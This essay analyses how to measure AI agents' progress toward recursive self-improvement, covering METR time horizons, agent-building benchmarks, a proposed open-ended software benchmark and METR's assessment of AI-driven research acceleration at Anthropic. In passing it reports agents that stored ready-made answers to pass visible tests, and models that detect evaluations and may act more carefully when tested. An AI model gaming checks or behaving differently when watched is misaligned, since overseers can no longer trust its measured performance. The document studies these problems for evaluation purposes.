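*P* is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β describes how sharply the chance falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 40 hours and β is 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a 10-hour task, a 95% chance on a task of about 2 hours, and a 99% chance only on tasks of up to 24 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks. But somebody who plans to let agents work on a program unsupervised will care more about the 99% horizon than the 50% one.

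Until November 2026, METR had about 230 tasks, none of them longer than 30 hours as of March (METR, 2026). Once models could solve the hardest tasks, few were left that could show the limits of their abilities. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that a difference of one task could have moved an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. From May, METR warned on its chart that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

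On 20 November, METR presented a new set with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

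The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, and errors in them affect the horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tried various assumptions about human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people made the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter, which would turn a 40-hour horizon into one of 92 or 17 hours. Equal steps on the chart also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

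A week-long horizon doesn't mean that an agent can replace an employee for a week. METR's tasks are mostly about software, are self-contained and have results that a computer can check. METR reported in January 2026 that the horizon was 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used two AI companies' own data on their daily work to estimate the horizon at 80% reliability, which was about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. Naam's comparison mixes different kinds of task, and employees may give a model the jobs that they find hardest to specify, but an agent told to "make this better" also gets a job that nobody has specified.

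METR's new set also includes a few tasks that call for judgement. In one, models design an AI evaluation that METR's staff could use in their research. A year earlier, every model's attempts were "clearly below the bar". Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", although METR didn't consider any of the designs good enough to use. This task is closer to unsupervised improvement than the rest of the set because people have to judge the result without an answer key, but METR had still decided in advance that it wanted an evaluation.

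### Building agents and training models

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 25 jobs of the kind a customer might commission. Ten were to build a complete agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. Ten were to add features to an existing agent, and five were to raise the score of an agent that already worked. For the first two kinds of job, the coding agents received a written requirement and two example cases. The researchers then froze each finished agent and ran it on six cases the coding agents had never seen.

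The best models averaged 19.1 points out of 100 for new agents and 31.6 for new features. For the other five jobs, AgentSWE measures how much of the gap between the starting score and 100 an agent closes:

$$\gamma = \frac{J_{\text{new}} - J_{\text{old}}}{100 - J_{\text{old}}}$$

*J* is an agent's score on held-out tasks, and raising it from 60 to 62 closes 5% of the gap to 100. No model closed more than 5% on average. Of 25 attempts, 13 made the agent better, nine made it worse and three made no difference. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 but no Claude model and nothing from the GPT-6 series, so current models may do considerably better.

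*RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to building a successor. An agent chooses training data for a small open model, sees how the trained model performs, and tries again with other data. The researchers fixed the model, the training method and the tests, and set a budget of 16 hours and $500. After training on data that Claude Opus 4.8 chose, the model solved 46% of a set of real bug reports, up from 12%. Two of the four agents made the model worse at answering a set of difficult science questions.

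The agents were better at finding a good idea than at building on it. In 14 of 24 runs, a later attempt beat the first one. But 23 runs continued after reaching their best result, and the final attempt was worse than that result in 18 of them and matched it in the other five. An agent can keep its best version, so these failures didn't ruin the outcome, but they cost money. Without a score, an agent wouldn't have known which version to keep.

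Meng and colleagues describe PostTrainBench as giving agents wider control over a model's training, including the method, settings and code. A good result on it can come from skilful engineering as well as from a good idea about what the model lacks. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a June 2026 article, mentions a further proposal, the Meta-Agent Challenge, which is meant to test whether AI systems are capable of recursive self-improvement. It comes from a team at the Chinese Information Processing Laboratory and elsewhere.

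Recursive self-improvement is also one of 11 fields in GDPx, a set of 206 tasks that the research firm SemiAnalysis released in November 2026. The best model scored 12% when GDPx was released. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that, later that month, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 16.4%. These totals cover all 11 fields, including law and chip design, so they are weak evidence about self-improvement. The leading model has the highest total even though Kan and colleagues call it "bad at SWE" (software engineering). Some models' totals are also lower because their safety systems blocked tasks in biology or computer security.

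| Benchmark | What people decide | What the agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | The task and the check for success | How to do the task |
| AgentSWE | The requirement or target score | The design of the new agent or the changes |
| RSIBench-Data | The model, the training method and the tests | The training data and when to stop |
| PostTrainBench | That a given model should improve | The data, method, settings and code |

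Two other tests have the same limit, because people set the problem in both. In the study that Hong reported, Epoch AI's staff graded agents' work by hand. TasteVal measured how well models choose experiments.

### An open request about a program people use

People can do part of the agents' work through the instructions they write. In one of AgentSWE's experiments, a coding agent built the PDF translator three times from the written requirement alone, and all three versions scored zero. When the agent was also given two example cases, the average score was 34.3.

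In a test of unsupervised improvement, the agents should get only what a new programmer would find on the first day, along with the instruction "make this better". They could have the program, its documentation, existing tests and old bug reports. They shouldn't get a list of faults written for the benchmark, or a score that rises when they do something right.

The program also needs real users. If researchers invent a membership program for a sports club, no accountant will miss the odd-looking column that the agents removed. The researchers can test for the column only if they think of it, and real users depend on many things that nobody would think to test. An unrealistic program may also change how the agents behave, because an agent that recognises a test may be more careful than usual. A November 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that recent models are getting better at telling safety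 evaluations from tests of ability, often because the environment looks fake.

Today's version of a program would be a better starting point than an old one, because if the program is well known, a model may remember from its training what the programmers did next. The agents would work on a copy, and some users who had agreed to take part would switch to it afterwards.

### Judging the new version

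Tests that the agents can see are weak evidence of improvement, even when the agents aren't trying to cheat. Wang and colleagues found 11 runs in which a newly built agent scored at least 90 on the example cases, but those agents averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases. One of these agents contained ready-made answers for its two examples. In the jobs that started from a working agent, scores rose by an average of 13.1 points on the visible tasks and 1.8 on the held-out ones.

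Held-out tests are harder to write when nobody knows what the agents will change. Some can check that the program still does what its users relied on. Others can be based on faults that users report after the agents have finished. If half the users keep the old version, the testers can see which faults the new version avoided and which it introduced.

A program can pass all of these tests and still have messy code, so people who maintain software also have to judge it, both by reading the code and by using the program. In AgentSWE, an AI judge reviewed the code of the newly built agents without running it. With the weakest model excluded, the judge gave an average of 44.2 points to agents that later scored zero and 45.8 to the others, so reading the code barely separated working agents from useless ones. Reading is still necessary, because running a program won't reveal the second copy of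 the club's export code.

The judges shouldn't know who made the changes, because some people distrust AI code and others are too easily impressed by it. A program's own maintainers would recognise the old version, so they can't compare old and new blindly. They could still blindly compare new versions made by a swarm, a single agent and a team of people. Maintainers of similar programs could compare the old version with the new ones.

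The benchmark should include some programs that maintainers have agreed beforehand need no work for now. Leaving those programs alone should count as a success, which it doesn't on most coding benchmarks. An agent that never changed anything would pass this part of the test, so these programs have to be mixed with ones that need work, and the agents can't be told which are which.

Finally, improvements have to outweigh damage. AgentSWE already requires a new feature to work without breaking the old ones. An open-ended benchmark would also have to measure the cost of later maintenance, which users don't see. One way is to have the same programmers, or the same coding agent, make ten ordinary changes to the old version and to the new one. If the changes take 40 hours in the old version and 50 in the new, the extra 10 hours count against the agents. The net value of their work is then

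$$N = S - R - M - H,$$

where *S* is the time that users save, *R* the time they lose to new faults, *M* the extra maintenance and *H* the time people spent directing the agents. The volunteer who maintained the spreadsheet library had to estimate the value of a change beforehand. A benchmark can measure it afterwards, and a program that the agents left alone has a net value of zero.

### Counting human help and computing power

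An agent's success may depend on human help that the results don't show. Wilson Lin rewrote the instructions for Cursor's swarm between runs, while the people supervising *Fusepoint* only restored network connections. A benchmark should record both kinds of help, including the time, the exact words and the reason. Restoring a connection gives the agents no information about the program, but telling them which file to look at does, as does restarting a run because the first result looked bad.

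Much of the human work happens before a run, when people improve the harness. The testers should therefore freeze the harness before they choose the programs. Otherwise its builders could test the agents on one of the programs, notice that they neglect speed, and add "check the speed" to the standard instructions.

Messages from users are a borderline case of supervision. A new programmer would read complaints, and an agent that asks users what they need is showing good judgement. But a user who explains exactly what is wrong and tests each repair is supervising the agent. A benchmark could run some projects with live messages from users and some without, and report the results separately.

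A method can also look better than another because it used more computing power. A swarm that uses ten times as much as a single agent gets ten times as many chances to find something useful. Spending matters a lot even with one agent. In a comparison by Meng and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data twice, once with high reasoning effort and once with the maximum. The trained model's score on bug reports rose from 35% to 52%, but the cost of training rose from $182 to $402. They ran each setting only once, so some of the difference may be luck.

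A single agent, a swarm and a team of people directing agents should each get the same computing budget per program. If the swarm does no better than the single agent, coordination has brought no benefit, except perhaps speed. If the team does much better than both, the agents were capable of better work but lacked direction. The computing budget doesn't cover the hours people spend directing the agents, so the formula counts them separately as *H*.

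### A swarm that raises its score and fails

Suppose a benchmark has 20 programs, five of which need no work. A single agent, a swarm and a supervised team each work on their own copy of every program, with $5,000 of computing per program. All the numbers are invented, and the hours are averages per program over the following year.

| Invented results | One agent | Swarm | Supervised team |
|---|---|---|---|
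| Visible tests passed (80% at the start) | 90% | 98% | 93% |
| Held-out tests passed (80% at the start) | 84% | 81% | 90% |
| Judges preferred the new version (of 15 programs that needed work) | 9 | 6 | 13 |
| Good programs no worse than before (of 5) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Hours saved for users | 30 | 45 | 50 |
| Hours lost to new faults | −12 | −40 | −5 |
| Extra hours of maintenance | −8 | −25 | −5 |
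| Hours of human direction | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| Net value in hours | 10 | −20 | 20 |

The swarm won easily on the visible tests, with a gain of 18 points, but gained only one point on the held-out tests. It did save users more time than the single agent did. In the club's program, for example, it made the registration form much quicker to fill in, but it also removed the accountant's column, and nobody noticed until January. The swarm rewrote four of the five good programs and left them worse.

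The swarm also needed help on two programs, where it got stuck and an engineer told it which file to look at. This took ten minutes in all, too little to change the hours in the table. Both runs still have to count as failures of unsupervised work, because the engineer supplied judgement that the swarm lacked.

The single agent has a positive net value. If a larger trial confirmed this, the result would refute the strong form of the claim, that agents can't improve software at all without people. It wouldn't refute the weak form, because the agent damaged two of the five good programs and an owner couldn't tell beforehand whether it would damage theirs.

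### Does each generation build a better one?

A swarm could pass this benchmark without any recursive self-improvement, because it could keep improving programs without getting better at improving them. A test for recursion must have agents improve other agents, and must compare how well successive generations do this.

Let *Q* be the average net value that an agent achieves on a set of fresh programs with a fixed computing budget. Agent *A* then gets an amount of computing *C* to improve agent *B*, and produces a new agent, *B*′. The gain per unit of computing is

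$$G(A, B) = \frac{Q(B') - Q(B)}{C}.$$

Suppose the original agent, $A_0$, builds a successor, $A_1$. If $Q(A_1)$ is higher than $Q(A_0)$, the successor is better at improving ordinary software. For recursion, it also has to be better at improving agents. Both agents should therefore work on the same starting agent with the same budget, and the successor should get further:

$$G(A_1, B) > G(A_0, B).$$

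The generations need a common starting point because improvements usually get harder to find. If each generation worked only on itself, a much more skilled later generation might make smaller gains than an early one that still had easy faults to fix.

The invented scores below show why a rising score isn't enough. In both cases, generation 0 scores 40, and the next three generations score 45, 50 and 55. Each generation gets $10,000 of computing to build its successor. The testers then give generations 0, 1 and 2 another $10,000 each to improve a copy of generation 0.

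| Agent doing the work | Score reached from 40, case A | Gain per $1,000 | Score reached from 40, case B | Gain per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 0 | 45 | 0.5 | 45 | 0.5 |
| Generation 1 | 45 | 0.5 | 47 | 0.7 |
| Generation 2 | 45 | 0.5 | 50 | 1.0 |

In case A, all three generations are equally good at improving agents. The scores rose because useful changes accumulated, and generation 0 could have made every one of them. In case B, each generation is better at improving agents than the one before, but still raised its successor's score by only 5 points because the remaining faults were harder to fix. Someone who saw only the scores 40, 45, 50 and 55 couldn't tell the two cases apart.

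The Darwin Gödel Machine paper reports a similar comparison, with a version in which the original agent made every change, but the goal was a higher score on coding tasks that people had set.

Testers also need new programs for each generation, because an agent may store a solution in its memory and pass it on, and a search that keeps the luckiest of many agents can produce false gains. They must also compare each successor with the unchanged agent or model it came from. In a small trial by Meng and colleagues, an agent running Kimi K2.6 chose training data for another copy of Kimi K2.6, which had scored 33% on a set of programming tasks before any training. Over several attempts, the trained model's score rose from 8% to 21%, which could be mistaken for self-improvement without the original score. The agent finally selected a version that scored 22%, which it had trained for one step on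 one short example to test whether training itself was lowering the score.

Progress might not speed up even if the result is positive. In case B the agents became twice as good at improving agents, which was only just enough to offset the growing difficulty. If their skill had grown more slowly, each generation would have gained less than the last. The testers therefore need to measure both the gains from a common start and the gains each generation actually achieved in its own successor.

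### Judges who disagree

Maintainers often disagree about code, and those in METR's study rejected some changes that their own projects had once merged. A benchmark that relies on maintainers' judgments will be noisy, but it can still work if there are enough comparisons and the errors don't favour one side.

Suppose the agents really improved a share *s* of the programs and damaged the rest, and a judge picks the better version with probability *a*. The judge will then prefer the new version in a share

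$$p = a\,s + (1 - a)(1 - s)$$

of the comparisons. If the agents improved 80% of the programs and judges are right 70% of the time, they will prefer the new version in only 62% of cases. The testers can work backwards from 62% to 80% if they know how reliable the judges are. To find out, they could slip in some pairs where the answer is certain, such as a program and a copy that somebody has deliberately damaged.

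Because these judges are noisy, the testers would need about 135 comparisons to have an 80% chance of telling a real preference from a coin toss, compared with about 20 if the judges were perfect. Adding judges won't correct a prejudice they share, such as a liking for long documentation. This is one reason to also measure users' time and maintenance hours, which don't depend on anyone's taste.

### Slow and expensive tests

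Showing that agents work reliably takes many programs. Suppose the agents damage none of the *n* programs in a benchmark. The highest rate of damage that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at the usual 95% level, is

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

If none of 20 programs is damaged, the true damage rate could still be as high as 14%. Lowering that upper limit below 5% takes about 60 programs without damage, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300.

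Running the same few programs repeatedly wouldn't solve the problem. Chance does affect results, as when three attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol at one AgentSWE job scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. But many failures recur. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Ten runs on a program that happens to suit an agent would make the agent look much more capable than it is.

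Running three contenders on 300 programs, with $5,000 of computing for each contender on each program, would cost $4.5 million, not including the judges' pay. Lee calculates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000, and experienced programmers might have to leave their jobs to do it. These are large sums for a university, though OpenAI spent millions on its Navier–Stokes proof.

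A smaller benchmark would still be useful, because clear successes on a few dozen programs could refute the strong form of the claim. Only refuting the weak form requires hundreds. The testers can also save money by running the cheapest checks first, since they don't need to pay a maintainer to read a new version that fails to start or loses data.

Waiting is harder to avoid, because some faults appear only when the accountant does the yearly accounts. If the time horizon METR measures keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold in a year, and the final results will describe models that hardly anyone still uses. The best compromise is probably to publish the held-out test results and the judges' verdicts within weeks, and add the maintenance figures when they arrive. The early results would be current, and after a few rounds the testers would know how well they predict the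 maintenance figures.

### People need managers too

Programmers have managers who set priorities and colleagues who review their code. Few companies would tell a group of them to "make this better" without further guidance. If a swarm does badly without such help, people might do just as badly, and then its failure would be evidence of a poor instruction more than of a weakness in AI.

A benchmark can answer this objection by testing human teams under the same conditions. The programmers should be experienced but new to the program, like the contractors in METR's timed tasks, because someone who has maintained it for ten years has information that the agents lack. These teams would get the same files, the same sentence and a budget of equal value, but no manager or outside reviewer. Other teams of similar skill would work on the same programs with a manager and an outside reviewer. The judges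 wouldn't know which versions came from people.

What matters is how much each side loses when supervision disappears:

$$D = (N_{\text{swarm, supervised}} - N_{\text{swarm, alone}}) - (N_{\text{people, supervised}} - N_{\text{people, alone}})$$

In the invented results, agents with human direction had a net value of 20 hours and the swarm alone had −20, a loss of 40 hours without supervision. This comparison is fair if the supervised team directed a swarm, but the testers would need another group if it directed a single agent. Suppose that human teams have a net value of 25 hours with a manager and a reviewer and 15 without, a loss of 10 hours. *D* is then 40 − 10 = 30 hours, and the swarm depends on supervision much more than people do. If the human teams also lost 40 hours, *D* would be zero, and there would be no special reason to say that AI needs supervision.

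A low *D* wouldn't make it safe to leave the swarm alone, since the swarm and the human teams might both do terrible work. The program's owner still needs to know whether the net value is positive and how often the program ends up worse. But the human teams would show what to expect from anyone given such a vague request. Lee points out that people struggle to judge human workers on long, loosely defined projects, so even this baseline would be new.

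## How far is better software from full recursive self-improvement?

A swarm could become very good at improving programs, and even other agents, while still running on a model that people had trained. Full recursive self-improvement would require agents to produce the next model themselves. Besides writing code, they would have to think of ways to improve the model, gather data, obtain chips, run the training and test the result. The new model would then have to do all of this better than the old one for the recursion to continue.

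### What it takes to build a successor

Agents already help with most of these jobs at the leading AI companies, but people still have a part in all of them.

| Part of the job | What agents do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Research ideas | Suggest experiments and run them | Choose the problems and decide which ideas to pursue |
| Code | Write most of it | Direct and review the work |
| Training data | Choose data for small models in experiments | Set the method, the tests and the budget |
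| Training runs | Watch for faults and trace their causes | Decide whether to scale up or pause |
| Computing power | Make code run faster on the chips | Buy the chips and divide them between projects |
| Evaluation | Run tests and grade answers | Decide what to test and whether to release the model |

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), people at the company still choose what to work on, pick which ideas and results to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI said its agents had reached the level of a "research intern", meaning they can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

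The agents do some tasks much better than others. OpenAI published more measurements in November, in a second *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents working without human help finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). So agents write most of the code but can't yet do even the coding alone.

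Much less is public about training data. In the RSIBench-Data experiments, agents chose data for a small model, and a bad choice wasted at most $500. Training a leading model costs far too much to repeat with every promising dataset.

Agents can get more out of existing chips, as Cursor's swarm did by writing faster GPU kernels. But people pay for the chips and build the data centres. Anthropic lists chip production, the electricity grid and connection capacity among the things that could slow AI progress even if the models were good enough.

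Evaluation may be the hardest part to hand over to AI. In METR's November tests, no model designed an evaluation that the staff considered useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A mistake in evaluation can carry over from one generation of models to the next. If a model wrongly selects a weaker successor, that successor does the next round of research and judges the result.

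No developer appears to have published a test of whether each new model is better at building models than the last when both start from the same point. Developers have published a lot of evidence on how much AI speeds up their own researchers, which is easier to measure.

### Eight times as much code

The amount of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day hardly changed from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as the models worked alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May.

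Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. METR researcher Kwa (2026) tried to estimate the size of the overstatement.

AI may write more lines of code to do the same thing. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If the true factor is 1.83, the middle of Kwa's rough estimate, then eight times as many lines is only about 4.4 times as much working code. Cursor's two database engines differed even more in length, with the old swarm's over six times as long as the new one's.

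People also have agents write things they would never have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of all the tasks in a project and a complete rerun of a project's statistics for one check. Such code may be worth very little, but some of the extra work is worth more. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its previous level. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, so nobody would have made them.

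The biggest correction is that researchers do much more than write code. Kwa uses a standard economic formula in which a researcher's output depends on both coding and other work. If AI helps only with the coding, the researcher's total output rises by the factor

$$U = M^{\beta},$$

where *M* is the increase in code and β is the share of time that the researcher spent coding before AI. With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, *U* is about 2.8. With the corrected figure of 4.4, it's about 2.1. Kwa's own best guess is 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

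Research also needs computing power for experiments, and agents don't increase that. Using an estimate that labour counts for 55% and computing for 45%, Kwa calculates that researchers who get 2.8 times as much done would speed up the research as a whole by

$$2.83^{0.55} \approx 1.77.$$

By this reasoning, eight times as much code would mean less than twice as much progress. This estimate leaves out any help with work other than coding, so the true figure could be higher.

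Anthropic's staff give larger estimates of their own output. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 employees was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the real gain was somewhat lower. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In METR's early 2025 trial, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers had older models and less practice with them, but the trial is a good reason to look for evidence other than self-reports.

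### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

If AI speeds up research, Anthropic's models should be improving faster than before. METR examined this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR is a nonprofit funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for such work (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026), although AI companies give it access and let it use their models for free.

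Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working on the estimate from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The data covered models that Anthropic hadn't released. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR couldn't try those models itself, but it hadn't asked to.

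The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

| Estimate | New pace as a multiple of the old one |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval of the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
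| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa notes, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and not the choice of models. The wider range comes mainly from assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. An index like this also has no natural unit, so a five-point rise this year may represent more or less real progress than the same rise two years ago.

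METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the comparison with them is misleading.

All of these figures come from well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that can be graded. A model could improve twice as fast at such tasks without improving any faster at choosing a research problem. METR itself says it is uncertain how the scores relate to ability in the wider world.

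### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. METR says this is a subjective guess.

The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace, not the share of research that AI does. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 80% of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7.

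Anthropic's staff don't agree on the cause. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls on the company's chat system, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very loose evidence.

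Outsiders can't check the estimate of 80%. Anthropic had the right to redact information that wasn't already public, and METR says the redactions removed most of the evidence it had found most informative. The stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say where a redaction mattered but couldn't describe the redacted material. Even the full evidence might not settle the question, because much of it, according to METR, had several plausible interpretations. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

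The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters for Anthropic because its safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic reaches the threshold when capabilities improve twice as fast as their best sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

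In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

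Anthropic's speedup could also have happened without help from AI. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts, points out that OpenAI's scores on Epoch AI's public index also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when agents were too weak to have caused the change. The rise began when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which it trained by large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later.

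This objection is serious because OpenAI's scores kept rising at the faster pace for some time, so a lasting doubling doesn't prove that AI is helping with the research. METR partly agrees, since it also thinks other factors mattered a lot in late 2025. Its view of 2026 rests largely on evidence that nobody outside can see. A new training method should raise the pace once, while feedback from steadily improving AI should keep raising it, but a single year of scores is too short to tell which is happening.

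Some of the rise may also be a single jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that a sudden improvement when the Mythos models appeared, followed by a pace 1.63 times the earlier one, fits them fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could believe in a jump without later acceleration, but that the unreleased models' scores rule this out. Adding those scores raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

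### Why research can speed up while people stay involved

It may seem that people can't have much of a role left if research is going twice as fast because of AI. But research can accelerate a great deal while people keep all of the decisions that matter most. Let *h* be the share of the original work that only people can do, and let *s* be the speedup of everything else. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

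$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{h + \dfrac{1-h}{s}}.$$

Suppose a researcher used to spend 100 hours on a project, 10 of them choosing the question and judging the results, and 90 writing code and running experiments. If agents now do the 90 hours of work 20 times as fast, that part takes 4.5 hours and the whole project takes 14.5, about 6.9 times as fast as before. The researcher's 10 hours now make up more than two thirds of the project, up from a tenth.

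The speedup can never exceed 1/*h*, however fast the agents become. Here the limit is 10, because the researcher still needs 10 hours.

| Share left to people | Agents 5 times as fast | 20 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 2% | 4.6 | 14.5 | 33.6 | 50 |

Once agents are fast, giving them another part of the job helps more than making them faster. In the example, making agents 100 times as fast instead of 20 raises the overall speedup from 6.9 to 9.2. If agents stayed at the old speed but could also do half of the researcher's 10 hours of work, the overall speedup would rise to 10.3. This is why better research taste could speed up AI progress more than further improvement in coding.

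Anthropic describes direction-setting as a single-digit percentage of the work, which would put the limit on the speedup above 10. It argues that AI would therefore speed up research greatly even if Claude never acquired good research taste. This follows from the arithmetic as long as the human share stays small. But agents that produce more work also give people more to check. Suppose the researcher spends 4 of the 10 hours on review. If the agents' code is twice as long as a person's would have been, review takes 8 hours, the project takes 18.5 hours, and the speedup falls from 6.9 to 5.4.

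The formula also leaves out time that neither people nor agents can shorten. An agent may set up an experiment in an afternoon and then wait days for the training to finish. If 30 of the 100 hours were spent waiting like this, the agents would speed up only 60 hours of work, and the project would take 10 + 30 + 3 = 43 hours. The speedup would be 2.3, and faster agents could not raise it above 2.5.

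A researcher can direct other projects while waiting for agents to finish one. If each project needs 10 hours of the researcher's time, the researcher can direct four in a 40-hour week, provided there are enough chips for agents to work on all four at once. Each project still takes as long as the formula predicts, but the researcher completes ten times as many as before. Even this arrangement can't exceed the limit of 1/*h*, because each project still takes 10 hours of the researcher's time.

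Researchers can exceed this limit by changing how they work. The formula assumes that every project needs the same mixture of work as before, and Anthropic's code figures contradict this. Kwa shows that if coding took half of researchers' time and they needed other work in fixed proportion to it, even instant coding could only double the amount of code, because they would have only twice as much time for everything else. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code, so they must be working differently. Perhaps they now run ten experiments where they once thought hard about which one to run. That would reduce the share of work that only people can do, and raise the limit. Or perhaps much of the extra code has little value, in which case the limit still holds for useful research.

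### When improvement would sustain itself

A new tool can double the pace of research once without leading to further speedups. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if better AI speeds up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham, Althoff, Parker Whitfill of METR and others, models this as a set of feedback loops. Each link in a loop has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Whether AI progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop.

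A simplified version with one loop shows how this works. It uses two quantities:

- *K* is the capability of the AI software.
- *L* is the amount of research work that people and agents do per month.

Three elasticities connect them. If *K* rises by 1%, better agents raise *L* by *a*%. If *L* rises by 1%, the pace of progress rises by *b*%, where *b* is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work and share the same chips. And if *K* rises by 1%, the pace falls by *d*%, because researchers have already used the easier ideas. The growth rate of *K* is then

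$$g = c\,L^{b}K^{-d},$$

where *c* is a constant. Since *L* grows in proportion to $K^{a}$, this becomes

$$g = c\,K^{ab-d}.$$

Progress speeds up by itself if *ab* is greater than *d*, stays steady if they are equal, and slows down if *ab* is smaller. Equivalently, it speeds up when the product around the loop, *ab*/*d*, is greater than 1.

In the following invented example, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.5, and the first doubling of capability takes 12 months. Only the difficulty of finding new ideas varies.

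| Difficulty *d* | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 months | 9.7 | 7.9 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 12 months | 14.8 | 18.2 | 22.4 |

AI helps with the research equally well in all three rows, but only in the first does progress speed up.

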